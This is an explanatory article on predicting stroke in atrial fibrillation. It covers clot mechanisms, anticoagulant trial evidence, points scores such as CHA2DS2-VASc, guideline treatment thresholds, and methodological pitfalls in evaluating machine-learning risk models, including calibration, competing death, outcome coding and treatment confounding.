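# Machine-learning prediction of stroke in atrial fibrillation, and fairness in anticoagulation decisions

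## Atrial fibrillation, stroke and the decision to anticoagulate

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm in which the upper chambers of the heart, the atria, quiver instead of contracting. Blood lingers in them and can clot. If a clot travels to the brain and blocks an artery, it causes an ischemic stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, stop most of these strokes, but they also raise the risk of bleeding, sometimes inside the skull. Doctors therefore estimate each patient's risk of stroke before prescribing them, and since 2001 they have mostly used short points scores. Researchers now also fit machine-learning models to patient records, usually to predict stroke within the next one or two years. Researchers do not yet know how much these models add to the scores, or whether they work equally well for Black and White patients and for women and men.

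AF is common. *Global burden of atrial fibrillation/atrial flutter and its attributable risk factors* puts the number of people living with AF or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, at 52.55 million in 2021, with about 4.5 million new cases that year. In *Minimum National Prevalence of Diagnosed Atrial Fibrillation*, Noubiap, Tang and Teraoka (2024) estimated that at least 10.55 million adults in the United States, or 4.48% of the adult population, have a diagnosis. They started with the records of nearly 30 million adults who had acute or procedural care in California between 2005 and 2019, according to Elizabeth Fernandez of the University of California, San Francisco. The estimate is a minimum because many people with AF have no symptoms and are never diagnosed. In *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia*, Yazdi, Kadiyala and Chugh (2025) give the lifetime risk of AF in the United States as one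 in three for White people and one in five for Black people.

Ischemic stroke causes more than three million deaths worldwide each year, out of almost eight million cases, according to *Mechanisms and Prediction of Ischemic Stroke in Atrial Fibrillation Patients* (Aarnink, Zabern and colleagues, 2023). AF makes a person about five times as likely to have one. The European Society of Cardiology links one in five strokes to AF in its guideline on the condition (ESC, 2024).

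### How the clot forms

Pathologists explain clots with Virchow's triad: sluggish or disturbed blood flow, a damaged or activated vessel lining, and blood that clots too readily. Aarnink and colleagues find all three in AF. The left atrium doesn't contract properly, so blood stagnates there, especially in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch in its wall, where ultrasound sometimes shows it drifting like sludge. Slow flow also makes the lining produce less nitric oxide, which normally discourages clotting, and blood tests in people with AF show raised markers of clotting activity. In patients whose AF did not come from rheumatic heart disease, a 1996 review by Blackshear and Odell located 91% of left atrial clots in the appendage.

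A later randomized trial, LAAOS III, directly tested the appendage's role in stroke. It enrolled 4,770 people with AF who were having heart surgery anyway, and surgeons closed the appendage in one of the two groups, according to the 2023 US *Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar, Chung and colleagues, 2024). Over a mean of 3.8 years, 4.8% of that group had a stroke or a systemic embolism (a clot that lodges elsewhere in the body), compared with 7.0% of the other group. Most patients in both groups were taking anticoagulants, so the closure prevented strokes that the drugs had not. This is good evidence that the appendage is a cause of strokes and not just a place where clots are found.

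Pooling during episodes of AF does not seem to explain all of the stroke risk, though. If it did, strokes would follow closely on episodes, and people in permanent AF would have far more strokes than people whose AF comes and goes. Aarnink and colleagues report that the timing is less clear-cut and that the risk is only slightly higher when AF is persistent. Some of the risk may come from the atrial wall itself, which scars and stretches, sometimes before any AF appears. Both the US and the European guidelines therefore recommend that doctors disregard the pattern of AF when deciding whether to prescribe an anticoagulant. Prediction has to rely on the patient's age and other illnesses.

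### What the drugs prevent and what they cost

Warfarin, a tablet that doctors have prescribed since the 1950s, blocks the action of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting factors. The right dose varies with diet and other medicines, so patients need regular blood tests to keep their INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, between 2 and 3. Even in the large trials of the 2000s and 2010s, patients were within that range only 55% to 66% of the time on average, depending on the trial.

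The case for warfarin rests on six older trials with 2,900 patients, which compared it with placebo or no treatment. Relias Media's *Stroke Prevention in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* gives yearly stroke rates in their control groups of 4.6% for patients with no earlier stroke and about 12% for those who had already had one. Warfarin cut strokes by about 60%. For patients with no earlier stroke, that is a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, or one stroke prevented for every 36 patients treated for a year. For those with an earlier stroke, it is 7.2 points, or one for every 14. Unbound Medicine's *Warfarin superior to antiplatelet treatment for A Fib* gives similar rough figures of one in 40 and one in 14.

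The benefit of an anticoagulant therefore depends on the patient's untreated risk (the risk without an anticoagulant), which is why it is useful to predict stroke in AF. For a patient whose untreated risk is only 0.5% a year, the same 60% reduction would prevent one stroke for every 333 patients treated for a year, and all 333 would be exposed to the risk of bleeding.

In the trials, warfarin also increased major bleeding outside the skull by at most about 0.3 percentage points a year. Bleeding inside the skull is rarer but more serious. *Oral anticoagulants versus antiplatelet therapy for preventing stroke* (Aguilar, Hart and Pearce, 2007) compared warfarin and related drugs with antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin in patients without an earlier stroke. The anticoagulants reduced strokes by about a third but roughly doubled the odds of intracranial bleeding (odds ratio 1.98, 95% confidence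 interval 1.20 to 3.28). Deaths from all causes were similar in the two groups. The participants in the early warfarin trials had a mean age of 69, and 29% were women, so the bleeding rates in those trials may well underestimate the risk for the older and frailer people whom doctors treat today.

Direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), namely apixaban, dabigatran, edoxaban and rivaroxaban, block a single clotting factor each and need no routine INR tests. In pooled data from 71,683 trial patients, which the ESC cites, standard doses of DOACs did better than warfarin on most counts:

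- stroke or systemic embolism: hazard ratio 0.81, that is, a rate 19% lower (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91)
- death from any cause: 0.90 (0.85 to 0.95)
- intracranial bleeding: 0.48 (0.39 to 0.59)
- other major bleeding: 0.86 (0.73 to 1.00), a difference that chance could explain

Gastrointestinal bleeding increased, however, with a relative risk of 1.25 (1.01 to 1.55). The four drugs are also not interchangeable. *Oral anticoagulants for prevention of stroke in atrial fibrillation*, an analysis of 23 trials and 94,656 patients, found the largest reduction in strokes and emboli for dabigatran at 150 mg twice daily (odds ratio 0.65 against warfarin) and a clear reduction for apixaban (0.79). Edoxaban (0.86) and rivaroxaban (0.88) had intervals that just crossed 1.

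These trials compared DOACs with warfarin, so estimating the effect of DOACs against no treatment requires combining results from different decades. Patients on warfarin have about 40% as many strokes as untreated patients, and patients on a DOAC have 81% as many as those on warfarin. Multiplying the two (0.40 × 0.81 = 0.32) suggests that DOACs prevent roughly two thirds of strokes, though this estimate is more uncertain than either result alone. For patients who cannot take warfarin, the bleeding comparison closest to real life comes from the AVERROES trial, which compared apixaban with aspirin. The investigators stopped it early because apixaban prevented so many more strokes, and major bleeding was similar in the two groups. Both guidelines now advise against aspirin as a substitute for an anticoagulant.

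### The points scores

CHADS2 appeared in 2001 and merged the risk factors of two earlier schemes. The letters stand for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes and previous stroke, and the 2 means that stroke counts double. In 2010 Gregory Lip and colleagues extended it to CHA2DS2-VASc, which has two age bands and adds female sex and vascular disease, such as a past heart attack, angina or narrowed leg arteries. The 2024 European guideline uses CHA2DS2-VA, which drops the point for sex, though this change is disputed.

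| Item | CHADS2 | CHA2DS2-VASc | CHA2DS2-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 65–74 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, transient ischemic attack or embolism | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vascular disease | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Female sex | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest possible score | 6 | 9 | 8 |

(A transient ischemic attack, or TIA, is a brief blockage whose symptoms pass.)

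A hypothetical 68-year-old woman with AF takes tablets for high blood pressure and is otherwise well. Her CHADS2 score is 1, for hypertension. Her CHA2DS2-VASc score is 3, because her age and sex each add a point. Her CHA2DS2-VA score, which doesn't count sex, is 2.

Researchers convert a score into a risk by counting strokes among patients with that score. Joglar and colleagues reproduce such counts from a US cohort, ATRIA. Patients with her CHADS2 score had 1.20 strokes or emboli per 100 person-years, close to 1.2% a year, and patients with her CHA2DS2-VASc score had 1.66. In a Swedish cohort, people with a CHADS2 score of 1 had a rate of 2.4, twice the American figure. Across 15 cohorts, the yearly stroke rate for patients with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 was below 1% in four, between 1% and 2% in six, and above 2% in five. Within every cohort a higher score meant more strokes, so the scores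 put patients in roughly the right order, but they don't give a dependable percentage risk.

### When the guidelines advise treatment

That weakness matters because the US guideline sets its treatment thresholds as percentages of annual risk. Joglar and colleagues give their strongest recommendation (Class 1) for an anticoagulant when the estimated risk is at least 2% a year, which they equate with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of at least 2 in men or 3 in women. Between 1% and 2% a year, which they equate with a score of 1 in men or 2 in women, they consider treatment "reasonable" (Class 2a). They recommend DOACs over warfarin except in patients with a mechanical heart valve or moderate to severe narrowing of the mitral valve.

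The hypothetical patient scores 3, so the strongest recommendation applies to her. But patients with that score in the ATRIA cohort had a stroke rate of 1.66% a year, which is below the 2% threshold. Whether her risk is judged to be above the threshold therefore depends on whether one relies on the score or the cohort's observed rate.

The 2% threshold comes partly from a decision model that weighed simulated strokes against simulated bleeds, in which warfarin became the better choice once the stroke rate reached 1.7% a year. DOACs cause fewer intracranial bleeds than warfarin, so their threshold should be lower. About a third of the people in the trials of dabigatran and apixaban had a CHADS2 score of 0 or 1, which Joglar and colleagues take to mean a stroke risk of about 1% a year. The 1% threshold is an inference from these trial populations and the lower rate of intracranial bleeding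 with DOACs, and no trial has tested it as a cut-off.

The European rule looks simpler. The ESC recommends an anticoagulant at a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2 or more (Class I) and says doctors should consider one at a score of 1 (Class IIa). The invented patient also qualifies under this rule. The ESC does not set its own percentage threshold because it holds that population studies cannot determine the right level for an individual, but it notes that most available scores imply a threshold of 0.6% to 1.0% a year. The recommendation to treat patients at elevated risk has the highest evidence level (A), but the score cut-offs that define elevated risk have the lowest (C). The ESC found no good trial evidence that scoring patients improves their care, and it advises doctors to prefer a tool validated in the local population.

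Neither guideline recommends deciding whether to anticoagulate on a bleeding score alone. HAS-BLED, the best-known score, gives points for age, hypertension and previous stroke, which also raise the risk of stroke, so the patients it flags are often those who would benefit most from anticoagulation. In French national data, such scores barely distinguished patients who bled from those who did not. They are more useful for finding causes of bleeding that a doctor can remove, such as unnecessary use of ibuprofen or similar painkillers.

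The 2023 US guideline was still current in 2026. In August of that year, the US heart associations issued new measures for grading hospitals and clinics, all based on that guideline, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026). One measure calls for a documented stroke risk score every year, and another calls for DOACs where the guideline indicates them. Another encourages health systems to track treatment by sex, race and ethnicity. According to epocrates, a news and reference service for clinicians, the measures now accept validated scores other than CHA2DS2-VASc, so a machine-learning model could qualify if it is validated well enough.

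### From points to learned models

A points score is a sum of whole numbers that a doctor can add in her head. A learned model makes predictions using weights or rules fitted to patient data. The researcher supplies records of many past patients, each containing known facts (the features) and the outcome (the label, here stroke or no stroke). An algorithm then adjusts the model to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

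Logistic regression is the simplest kind. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a number $z$, and converts $z$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose, with invented weights, that

$z = -4.6 + 0.05 \times (\text{age} - 65) + 0.3 \times \text{hypertension}$

where hypertension is 1 if present and 0 if not. For the 68-year-old woman $z$ is −4.15 and her risk is 1.6%. At 74, with nothing else changed, $z$ is −3.85 and the risk is 2.1%. CHA2DS2-VASc gives her the same 3 points at both ages.

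Fitted weights can also correct the proportions between items. The GARFIELD-AF score, whose weights come from a regression on an international patient registry, has 0.80 for an earlier stroke and 0.16 for hypertension, a ratio of five to one. In CHA2DS2-VASc the ratio is two to one. (GARFIELD-AF shows that the border between clinical scores and learned models is blurry. What people usually mean by the latter is more features and a more flexible form.)

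Boosted trees are more flexible. A decision tree sorts patients through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have had a stroke and then whether they are over 75, with a predicted risk at the end of each branch. A single small tree predicts crudely. Boosting builds hundreds of trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the previous ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, appears often in the stroke literature.

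Unlike a plain sum of points, a tree-based model can let the effect of one feature depend on another. The ATRIA score includes one such interaction, specified by hand, in which an earlier stroke adds 8 points for someone under 65 but only 2 for someone aged 75 to 84, who already has many points for age. Boosted trees can learn interactions from the data, as can neural networks, which pass the features through layers of adjustable weights. However, people cannot see how these models reach a prediction just by reading them, as they can with a points score. Flexible models can also fit patterns peculiar to their training data that do not hold at other hospitals.

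### Judging a prediction

The table has eight invented patients and two invented models. The risks are far higher than real ones so that a table this small can include two strokes. Model 2 halves every risk from model 1.

| Patient | Risk, model 1 | Risk, model 2 | Stroke within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | yes |
| B | 40% | 20% | no |
| C | 30% | 15% | yes |
| D | 25% | 12.5% | no |
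| E | 20% | 10% | no |
| F | 12% | 6% | no |
| G | 8% | 4% | no |
| H | 5% | 2.5% | no |

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has a stroke above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUROC equals the c-statistic reported in medical papers. Two patients here had strokes and six did not, which gives 12 pairs of one patient with a stroke and one without. Patient A ranks above all six stroke-free patients and patient C above five of them, so 11 of the 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.92. Model 2 has the same AUROC because halving every risk does not change the order.

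Calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the share of patients who have the event, tells the models apart. The risks from model 1 add up to 200%, or two expected strokes, and two occurred. Those from model 2 add up to one. (Matching totals are only the crudest check. With enough patients one would also compare predicted and actual rates among those at low, middling and high risk.)

Doctors need a cut-off to turn a predicted risk into a treatment decision. Sensitivity is the share of later stroke patients whom the model labels high risk, and specificity is the share of stroke-free patients whom it labels low risk. With a cut-off at 22%, model 1 flags A, B, C and D, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%. Raising the cut-off to 35% increases specificity to 83% but misses patient C, so sensitivity falls to 50%. At the 22% cut-off, model 2 flags only A, so C again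 goes untreated, even though model 2 ranks patients exactly as well as model 1. When a guideline sets a fixed threshold of 2% a year, a poorly calibrated model can therefore lead to the wrong treatment decisions, whatever its AUROC.

Real c-statistics are much lower than 0.92. Joglar and colleagues list one comparison in which CHA2DS2-VASc had a c-statistic of 0.63 and ATRIA had 0.66, and another in which CHA2DS2-VASc had 0.67 and GARFIELD-AF had 0.71. Machine-learning models have tended to score slightly higher than CHA2DS2-VASc on the same records.

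A stroke risk score can perform much worse in new data than in its first study. CHADS2 had a c-statistic of 0.82 in 2001, but only 0.561 in the data used to introduce CHA2DS2-VASc nine years later. The new score reached 0.606 in those data, and the two scores' wide confidence intervals largely overlapped. Such drops are why researchers call for external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a different place or source than those used to build it. Joglar and colleagues cite a count of 82 validation studies for CHA2DS2-VASc and four for GARFIELD-AF. Yazdi and colleagues point out that many machine-learning models for AF have never been tested outside the institution that built them.

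### Two ways to be wrong

If a doctor relies on an estimate of stroke risk that is too low, the patient goes untreated and may have a stroke that an anticoagulant would probably have prevented. If the estimate is too high, the patient takes a drug she did not need and may bleed from it.

Sensitivity and specificity correspond only loosely to these errors. Most people falsely labelled "high risk" never have a major bleed, and some who are correctly labelled have a stroke despite the drug. Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether treatment was the right decision. Of 1,000 untreated patients with a stroke risk of exactly 2% a year, 20 will have a stroke in the next twelve months. Warfarin would prevent stroke in about 12 of them, but nobody can tell beforehand which 12, and it would cause up to three additional major bleeds outside the skull and a smaller number inside it. Treating all 1,000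 can be the right decision even if treatment turns out to have been needless for the few who bleed.

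## What a stroke model should predict to guide treatment

### The treatment threshold

An anticoagulant is worth taking when the strokes it prevents outweigh the bleeds it causes. Let $r$ be a patient's untreated risk of stroke over the next year, $E$ the share of strokes that the drug prevents, $b$ the added yearly risk of a major bleed, and $w$ the harm of a major bleed as a fraction of the harm of a stroke. Treatment does more good than harm when

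$rE > bw$

Dividing both sides by $E$ gives the treatment threshold, the untreated risk at which benefit and harm balance:

$r^* = bw/E$

With illustrative values of $E = 0.65$ and $b = 0.8\%$ a year, the threshold is 0.8% / 0.65 = 1.23% a year for someone who thinks a major bleed is as bad as a stroke ($w = 1$), and 0.62% for someone who thinks it is half as bad ($w = 0.5$). An untreated stroke risk of 1% a year falls between these thresholds, so two doctors who agree on all the medical facts about a patient could still disagree about whether to prescribe an anticoagulant.

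To use this formula, a doctor needs $r$ as a percentage, not just a rank. It must cover the same period as $b$ and apply to a patient who takes no anticoagulant. Medical records do not contain that number directly, because many high-risk patients already take an anticoagulant.

Researchers usually estimate the threshold with a Markov model, a simulation in which imaginary patients move between states such as "well", "disabled by a stroke" and "dead" with set probabilities. They add up the results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with a disability as less. The 1.7% threshold for warfarin comes from the model in *Moving the Tipping Point* (Eckman, Singer and colleagues, 2010). The same researchers put the threshold at 0.9% for a newer and safer drug, according to Medical Xpress (2010).

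Winstén, Langén and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation*, repeated the analysis with current data on DOACs. They simulated 70-year-olds for 20 years and found that the benefits of treatment equalled its harms at an untreated stroke risk of 0.65% a year. Eckman and colleagues' threshold of 0.9% is higher partly because they compared the new drug with aspirin instead of no treatment. In their results, the curves for the new drug and no treatment cross at about 0.7%. This agreement is reassuring, although both models rely partly on the same old warfarin trials.

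Winstén and colleagues also let $E$ vary with stroke risk, whereas the simple formula assumes it is the same for everyone. In trials of people whose AF had been detected only by an implanted device, and whose untreated stroke rate was about 1% a year, DOACs cut strokes by 32%. The usual estimate is 68%, for patients whose untreated rate is about 6% a year. One possible reason for the difference is that fewer of the strokes in low-risk patients come from clots in the heart. The team drew a straight line between these two points to estimate $E$ at the rates in between. With $E = 0.32$, $b = 0.8\%$ and $w = 0.5$, the formula's threshold doubles to 1.25%. It is uncertain whether DOACs work as poorly in low-risk patients whose AF was diagnosed in the usual way, since no placebo-controlled trial has tested the drugs specifically in these patients.

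The simulation's break-even point is only 0.65% because a major bleed has much less weight in it than a stroke. At an untreated stroke risk of 1% a year, its inputs imply that treating 100 patients for a year prevents 0.32 strokes and causes about 0.82 major bleeds, yet treatment still comes out ahead. In the trials, 82% of major bleeds were outside the skull, and most people recover from those. The break-even point implies a $w$ of about a quarter, though this is approximate because in the simulation the drug also changes how severe strokes and bleeds are.

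Close to the treatment threshold, the choice to anticoagulate makes little difference on average. At an untreated stroke risk of 0.4%, treatment reduced QALYs by 0.01 over 20 years. It added 0.13 QALYs (about a month and a half) at 1%, 0.53 at 2% and 1.00 at 3%. Raising a patient's estimated risk from 0.6% to 0.7% therefore achieves almost nothing, and a prediction model helps most when it identifies patients whose risk is far above what their doctors assumed.

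The risk threshold for treatment is also uncertain. When Winstén and colleagues varied the estimated drug effects within their margins of error, about half the simulations favored treatment at stroke risks between 0.5% and 0.9%, and more than 90% did so only at risks above 2.6%. Their analysis left out minor bleeds, costs and missed doses, all of which weaken the case for treating people at low risk. Given these limits, the US guideline's round figure of 1% is defensible.

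### Why one or two years

A doctor can compare a one-year prediction directly with the US guideline's yearly thresholds, but must first convert a two-year prediction. A risk of 4% over two years is about 2% a year if strokes occur at a steady rate, but they may cluster soon after diagnosis. In *Interpretable Independent Recurrent Networks for Forecasting Stroke in Atrial Fibrillation*, Hsu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) followed 7,710 patients at a hospital in Taipei. Of these, 788 had a stroke or TIA, 672 of them within a year of their first recorded AF. Halving the two-year risk for these patients would have badly understated their risk in the first year.

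A much longer horizon is of little use in this decision because a risk estimate goes out of date as people with AF get older and develop diabetes or heart failure, and the doctor can start or stop the drug at the next review. Winstén and colleagues reran their simulation over five years because patients may not stay at one level of risk for two decades. For someone with a stroke risk of 1% a year, the gain from treatment shrank to 0.01 QALYs, or a few days. A much shorter horizon leaves few strokes to learn from. Among 10,000 patients with a risk of 1.5% a year, about 150 have a stroke in a year and only 12 or 13 in a month.

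Death also distorts long-range estimates. A patient who dies of cancer can no longer have a stroke, so statisticians call death a competing event. Suppose that each year 3% of the surviving, stroke-free patients have a stroke and 20% die of something else. Of 1,000 patients, 30 have a stroke in the first year. That leaves 770 at risk, of whom 23 have a stroke in the second year and 18 in the third. The three-year total is 71, but multiplying the first year's count by three gives 90.

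In *Overestimation of anticoagulant benefit in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Shah, van Walraven and colleagues measured this effect in 7,933 participants from 12 randomized trials. They estimated each person's absolute reduction in strokes and emboli in two ways. The guideline method applied the drug's average effect to the yearly rate for the patient's CHA2DS2-VASc score. The second method used the same patient information in a model that accounted for death and for a benefit that slows over time.

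| Years after starting | Median reduction, guideline method | Median reduction, allowing for death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 6.3% |

At one year the two methods nearly agree, which is a good reason to predict over a short horizon. But these are averages, and the difference between the methods varies widely between patients. Over three years, the guideline method overstated the reduction by 5.9 percentage points in the tenth of participants with the shortest life expectancy, and understated it by 1.2 points in the tenth with the longest.

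Death prevents future bleeds as well as future strokes, so it reduces both sides of the inequality. The guideline threshold is therefore not necessarily wrong for frail patients to the same degree. Death mainly reduces the benefit of treatment, which may then not seem worth a daily tablet to someone with two years to live.

### The days after an episode

Some researchers have tried to predict stroke over a much shorter period, on the theory that clots form during an episode of AF and travel to the brain soon after. They can check this timing with pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which can record the heart rhythm continuously.

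*Temporal Association Between Episodes of Atrial Fibrillation and Risk of Ischemic Stroke* used a case-crossover design, with each patient as their own control. It included 891 people with a device who had an ischemic stroke after at least 120 days of continuous recording. The researchers compared the 30 days before the stroke with a period 91 to 120 days before it, looking for days with at least 5.5 hours of AF. Sex, diabetes and other factors that stayed fixed over those four months cannot explain a difference between the two periods in the same person.

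Most patients had such AF in both periods or in neither, so they provided no information on timing. Of the remaining 66, 52 had it only in the month before the stroke and 14 only in the earlier month, an odds ratio of 3.71 (95% interval 2.06 to 6.70), according to *Temporal Association Between Episodes of Atrial Fibrillation and Risk of Ischemic Stroke* (2021). The odds ratio was highest, at 5.00, in the five days after an episode, and the excess risk then faded quickly. An earlier device study by Mintu Turakhia found a similar four- to fivefold short-term increase, according to *The variability and burden of severe sleep apnea*. It is less certain how long an episode must be to matter. In the ASSERT trial, only episodes of at least 24 hours were associated with a higher risk of stroke, according to *Device-detected atrial fibrillation in a large remote-monitored cohort*.

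Daniel Singer, who led the 2021 study, told MDedge that its findings were strongly in favor of AF as a direct cause of stroke. That holds for strokes that follow an episode, but 76.5% of the 891 patients had no day with 5.5 hours of AF in either period, and had little or no AF in the four months before their stroke. Aarnink and colleagues cite a smaller study in which 73% of 40 device patients with a stroke or embolism had no atrial arrhythmia in the preceding 30 days. Strokes like these may come from the scarred atrial wall or from diseased arteries, and can happen at any time.

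The rhythm record alone cannot be used to predict a stroke that follows months of normal rhythm, which limits how well recent AF can predict stroke. In 2019, researchers used data from the US Veterans Health Administration to build a model that predicts near-term stroke from AF burden, the amount of time a patient spends in AF. Its AUROC in validation was about 0.70, which is respectable compared with the clinical scores.

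A near-term prediction also serves a different decision, whether to treat a patient for only a few days. A patient's usual untreated risk might be 0.5% a year, below the lower of the two illustrative thresholds. If an episode multiplies her risk by five for five days, her rate rises to 2.5% a year, and an anticoagulant makes sense for those days. Her chance of a stroke during them is still only about 1 in 2,900. This approach, which researchers are testing with smartwatches, requires continuous monitoring and a drug that she starts promptly. For a patient without a monitor, the doctor has to decide about long-term treatment, and a yearly risk is more useful.

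### Which strokes count

Researchers define stroke differently when they fit one-year models. Some count only ischemic strokes, while others add TIAs, emboli elsewhere in the body, or even pulmonary emboli (clots that lodge in the lungs). A broader definition gives the algorithm more events to learn from, but it raises the predicted risk without raising the risk of the event the threshold applies to. If a quarter of the events behind a prediction of 1.6% are TIAs, the predicted risk of stroke is 1.2%, just below the threshold for $w = 1$.

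*Ischemic stroke risk estimation in patients without oral anticoagulation*, a study of untreated German patients, argues for predicting ischemic stroke alone. A TIA does no lasting harm, and most pulmonary emboli start in the legs. There is a stronger case for including emboli that travel from the heart to other organs, since they come from the same clots as ischemic strokes and can be serious. Hsu and colleagues combined stroke with TIA, so their one-year event rate of almost 9% should not be compared with a 1% or 2% threshold.

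Most studies find strokes through the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter for billing or statistics. *Methodologic Differences Across Studies of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Quinn, Severdija and colleagues, 2018) lists ways these codes can lead to errors. Including vague codes, such as the one for a stroke not specified as a bleed or a blockage, finds more true cases but also more false ones. Counting secondary diagnoses inflates the rate, because a hospital may list an old stroke for a patient admitted with pneumonia, but counting only the main diagnosis misses a few real strokes. Death certificates can also wrongly list an old stroke as the cause of a recent death.

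Doctors can settle such cases by reading the charts, but this is slow. Only two of the nine large cohorts that Quinn and colleagues examined had checked their strokes this way, and both had lower stroke rates than the median. The other seven had rates about four times as high, though the interval around that ratio was very wide (1.06 to 15.70). Those seven also differed in other respects, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to unchecked codes.

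In *Improving dynamic stroke risk prediction in non-anticoagulated patients*, Lip, Tran and colleagues (2021) trained models on US insurance claims and counted both primary and secondary diagnoses of stroke. AF patients with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 0 had 3.59 strokes per 100 person-years. Winstén and colleagues cite a yearly risk of 0.4% for Finnish patients with a CHA2DS2-VA score of 0, about a ninth of that. Young, otherwise healthy Americans with AF seem unlikely to have so many strokes. The high rate more likely reflects old or suspected strokes in the claims.

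This problem is most serious for patients who have already had a stroke. A model can predict only first strokes, which excludes these patients, or it can predict the next stroke in all patients. The second target is more useful, since people with an earlier stroke are at high risk and also need a treatment decision. But a code entered at a follow-up visit may refer to the old stroke, and a model trained on such labels will overestimate how well past strokes predict new ones. Some researchers therefore ignore all events in a blanking period, such as the first seven days after the AF diagnosis. This also removes strokes that led doctors to discover the AF, but it excludes some genuine early strokes as well.

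The start date also matters, because a model should use only what was known on the day of the treatment decision and predict only what happens afterwards. Lip and colleagues broke this rule when they gave their models the time from the AF diagnosis to the end of follow-up, which nobody can know in advance. When a study requires two recorded diagnoses of AF, Quinn and colleagues recommend starting follow-up at the first. This includes early strokes, but it makes the early period look safer than it was, because patients who die before a second diagnosis never enter the study.

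Patients also disappear from the records when they move, change insurer or go to another hospital. If those who have a stroke are more likely to disappear, for instance into a nursing home, the estimated risk will be too low. A yes-or-no label makes the underestimate worse. Hsu and colleagues labelled every patient as having a stroke within a year or not, even though a quarter of them had at most 3.3 months of follow-up. A patient who left after three months without a stroke would have counted as stroke-free for all twelve. Survival models avoid this error by using each patient's data only up to their last day of follow-up, which is called censoring.

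### Observed risk is not untreated risk

Even with perfect records of strokes, a model learns from patients whose doctors have already acted. Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 4% a year, and 75% of them take a drug that cuts their risk by 65%. The quarter without the drug have a risk of 4%, and the rest have a risk of 1.4%. The observed rate is

$4\% \times (0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35) = 2.05\%$

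A perfectly calibrated model will predict 2.05% for this group. If the share treated later rises to 90%, the observed stroke rate drops to 1.66%, below the US guideline's 2% threshold. A doctor who mistook 1.66% for the risk without treatment might stop the anticoagulant that was keeping the rate low.

If doctors treated everyone at the same rate, one could recover untreated risk by scaling the predictions up. In practice they treat some patients more than others, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose the drug cuts stroke risk by 65%, and 90% of patients with an untreated risk of 4% take it, but only 20% of those with an untreated risk of 2% do. The observed rates are then 1.66% and 1.74%, so the model places the second group at higher risk. It may have an excellent AUROC for observed strokes and still direct treatment to the wrong people. Any difference in treatment between racial groups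 distorts a comparison of their risks in the same way.

The patients in Hsu and colleagues' study received anticoagulants as the guidelines advised. The model can therefore help identify people who remain at risk under usual care, but it does not estimate what would happen without treatment.

One remedy is to study only patients who take no anticoagulant, but these patients are unusual. Doctors withhold the drug from people who seem to be at very low risk of stroke, and from those who are frail, prone to bleeding or near death, so the estimated stroke risk can be too high or too low. As treatment becomes more common, untreated patients become fewer and less typical.

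The measured stroke rate depends heavily on who counts as untreated. Three of the nine cohorts in the analysis by Quinn and colleagues left out anyone who later started an anticoagulant. This removes many of the strokes, because a stroke is a strong reason to start treatment. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 untreated patients, 30 have a stroke within a year. Twenty of the 30 then start treatment, as do 200 others who have had no stroke. Excluding all 220 leaves 10 strokes in 780 patients, a rate of 1.3% instead of 3%.

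It is better to censor patients when they start treatment. Lip and colleagues followed each AF patient until the first stroke or the first anticoagulant, whichever came first, so a stroke that led to treatment still counted. This method is unbiased only if patients who start an anticoagulant would, without it, have had the same stroke risk as similar patients who do not start one. If doctors prescribe when a patient's health gets worse, as they tend to, the patients who remain untreated are healthier and the estimate is again too low.

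Causal models are meant to correct for this by estimating what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment. A common version gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble those doctors usually treat. If only one in four people with an earlier stroke goes without the drug, each of them counts four times, representing themselves and three treated patients. This works if the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices, but they often lack some, such as a history of falls or a patient's dislike of tablets. Where nearly everyone gets the drug, the estimate of what would happen without it also depends on a few unusual patients.

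Randomized trials avoid the problem because chance decided who got the drug. Shah and colleagues could therefore estimate the risk with and without an anticoagulant for every participant in their 12 trials. This makes trial data the best source for $E$, but they are a dated source for $r$ because the participants differ from patients today. Only 36% were women, some of those in the control groups took aspirin or low-dose warfarin, and stroke rates in AF have fallen since the early trials.

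### The same score, different stroke rates

These choices affect the published stroke rates. Quinn and colleagues compared nine cohorts with 497,578 patients in total. The stroke rate without anticoagulants ranged from 0.45% a year in the Women's Health Initiative, a US research study whose participants had a mean age of 66, to 7.03% a year in the Danish national patient registry. Some of that gap reflects real differences in risk, but two analyses of the same Taiwanese insurance system found rates of 1.28% and 3.71%, and the rate in Denmark was 56% higher than in neighboring Sweden even though the Danish patients had lower risk scores on average.

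Quinn and colleagues attribute much of the higher rate in the Danish study to definitions. The Danish researchers counted emboli, including those in the lungs, and identified strokes using a less specific diagnostic code and death certificates. The Swedish researchers left out patients who started anticoagulants later, which lowers the rate. The Danish study also recorded high blood pressure only in patients taking at least two types of medication for it. Patients with milder hypertension got no point for it, so patients with the same score were sicker in the Danish study than elsewhere.

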